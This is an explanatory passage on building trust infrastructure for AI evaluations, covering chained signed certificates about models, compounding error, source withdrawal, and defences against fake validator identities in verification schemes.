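No single organisation can check every part of a claim about a complex AI system, so signed statements are more useful if others can build on them. In *Towards AI safety infrastructure talk and outline*, Paul Bricman of Straumli AI proposed "neural certificate authorities", modelled on established internet infrastructure. One party signs statement A about a model and another signs statement B. A third party that trusts both can then issue statement C, which follows from A and B, possibly automatically.

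For example, a testing group might sign a statement that a model with a certain hash refused 475 of 500 prompts. A panel of experts might sign a statement that those prompts cover the harms in a hospital's policy. A certifier could combine the two and sign a statement that the model meets the hospital's 95% requirement. Anyone who doubted the conclusion could trace it back to the two earlier statements and would know whom to ask about each part. The talk's outline describes the idea only briefly, and Straumli was not yet using it.

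Such chains can make weak evidence look strong. If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 77%. Two certifiers may also appear to confirm each other when both relied on the same testing group. If that group withdraws its statement, every conclusion that depends on it needs to be rechecked, so each certificate has to list its sources and readers need a way to learn about withdrawals.

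Fake identities are a more basic problem, because one person can create a thousand signing keys. Suppose three known laboratories fail to reproduce a score and a developer sets up ten fake validators that confirm it. The developer would win a simple majority vote by ten to three.

In *Open Design Questions*, John (2026) suggests tying validators' accounts to an institutional email address or to ORCID, a system of identifiers for researchers. Co-authorship records and limits on the number of validators from one institution could help detect coordinated fakes. An ORCID identifier is weak protection by itself, because anyone can register one for free. ValiChord intends to admit only validators whom an institution has verified, which is stricter but gives somebody the power to decide which institutions qualify. Neither check transfers easily to AI validators, since one verified researcher could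 run hundreds of them.

The alternative is to admit everyone and let readers choose whose signatures count, as Hypercerts does. A reader who trusted only the three laboratories would ignore the ten fakes. This protects readers who know the field, but most will rely on somebody else's list of trusted signers, and whoever writes that list could drop a laboratory after seeing its unfavourable verdict. A buyer or regulator that plans to rely on several validators should therefore name them, and say how it will combine their verdicts, before any of them runs the test. PRML's nine fields have no place to record the validators' names or the rule for combining their verdicts.
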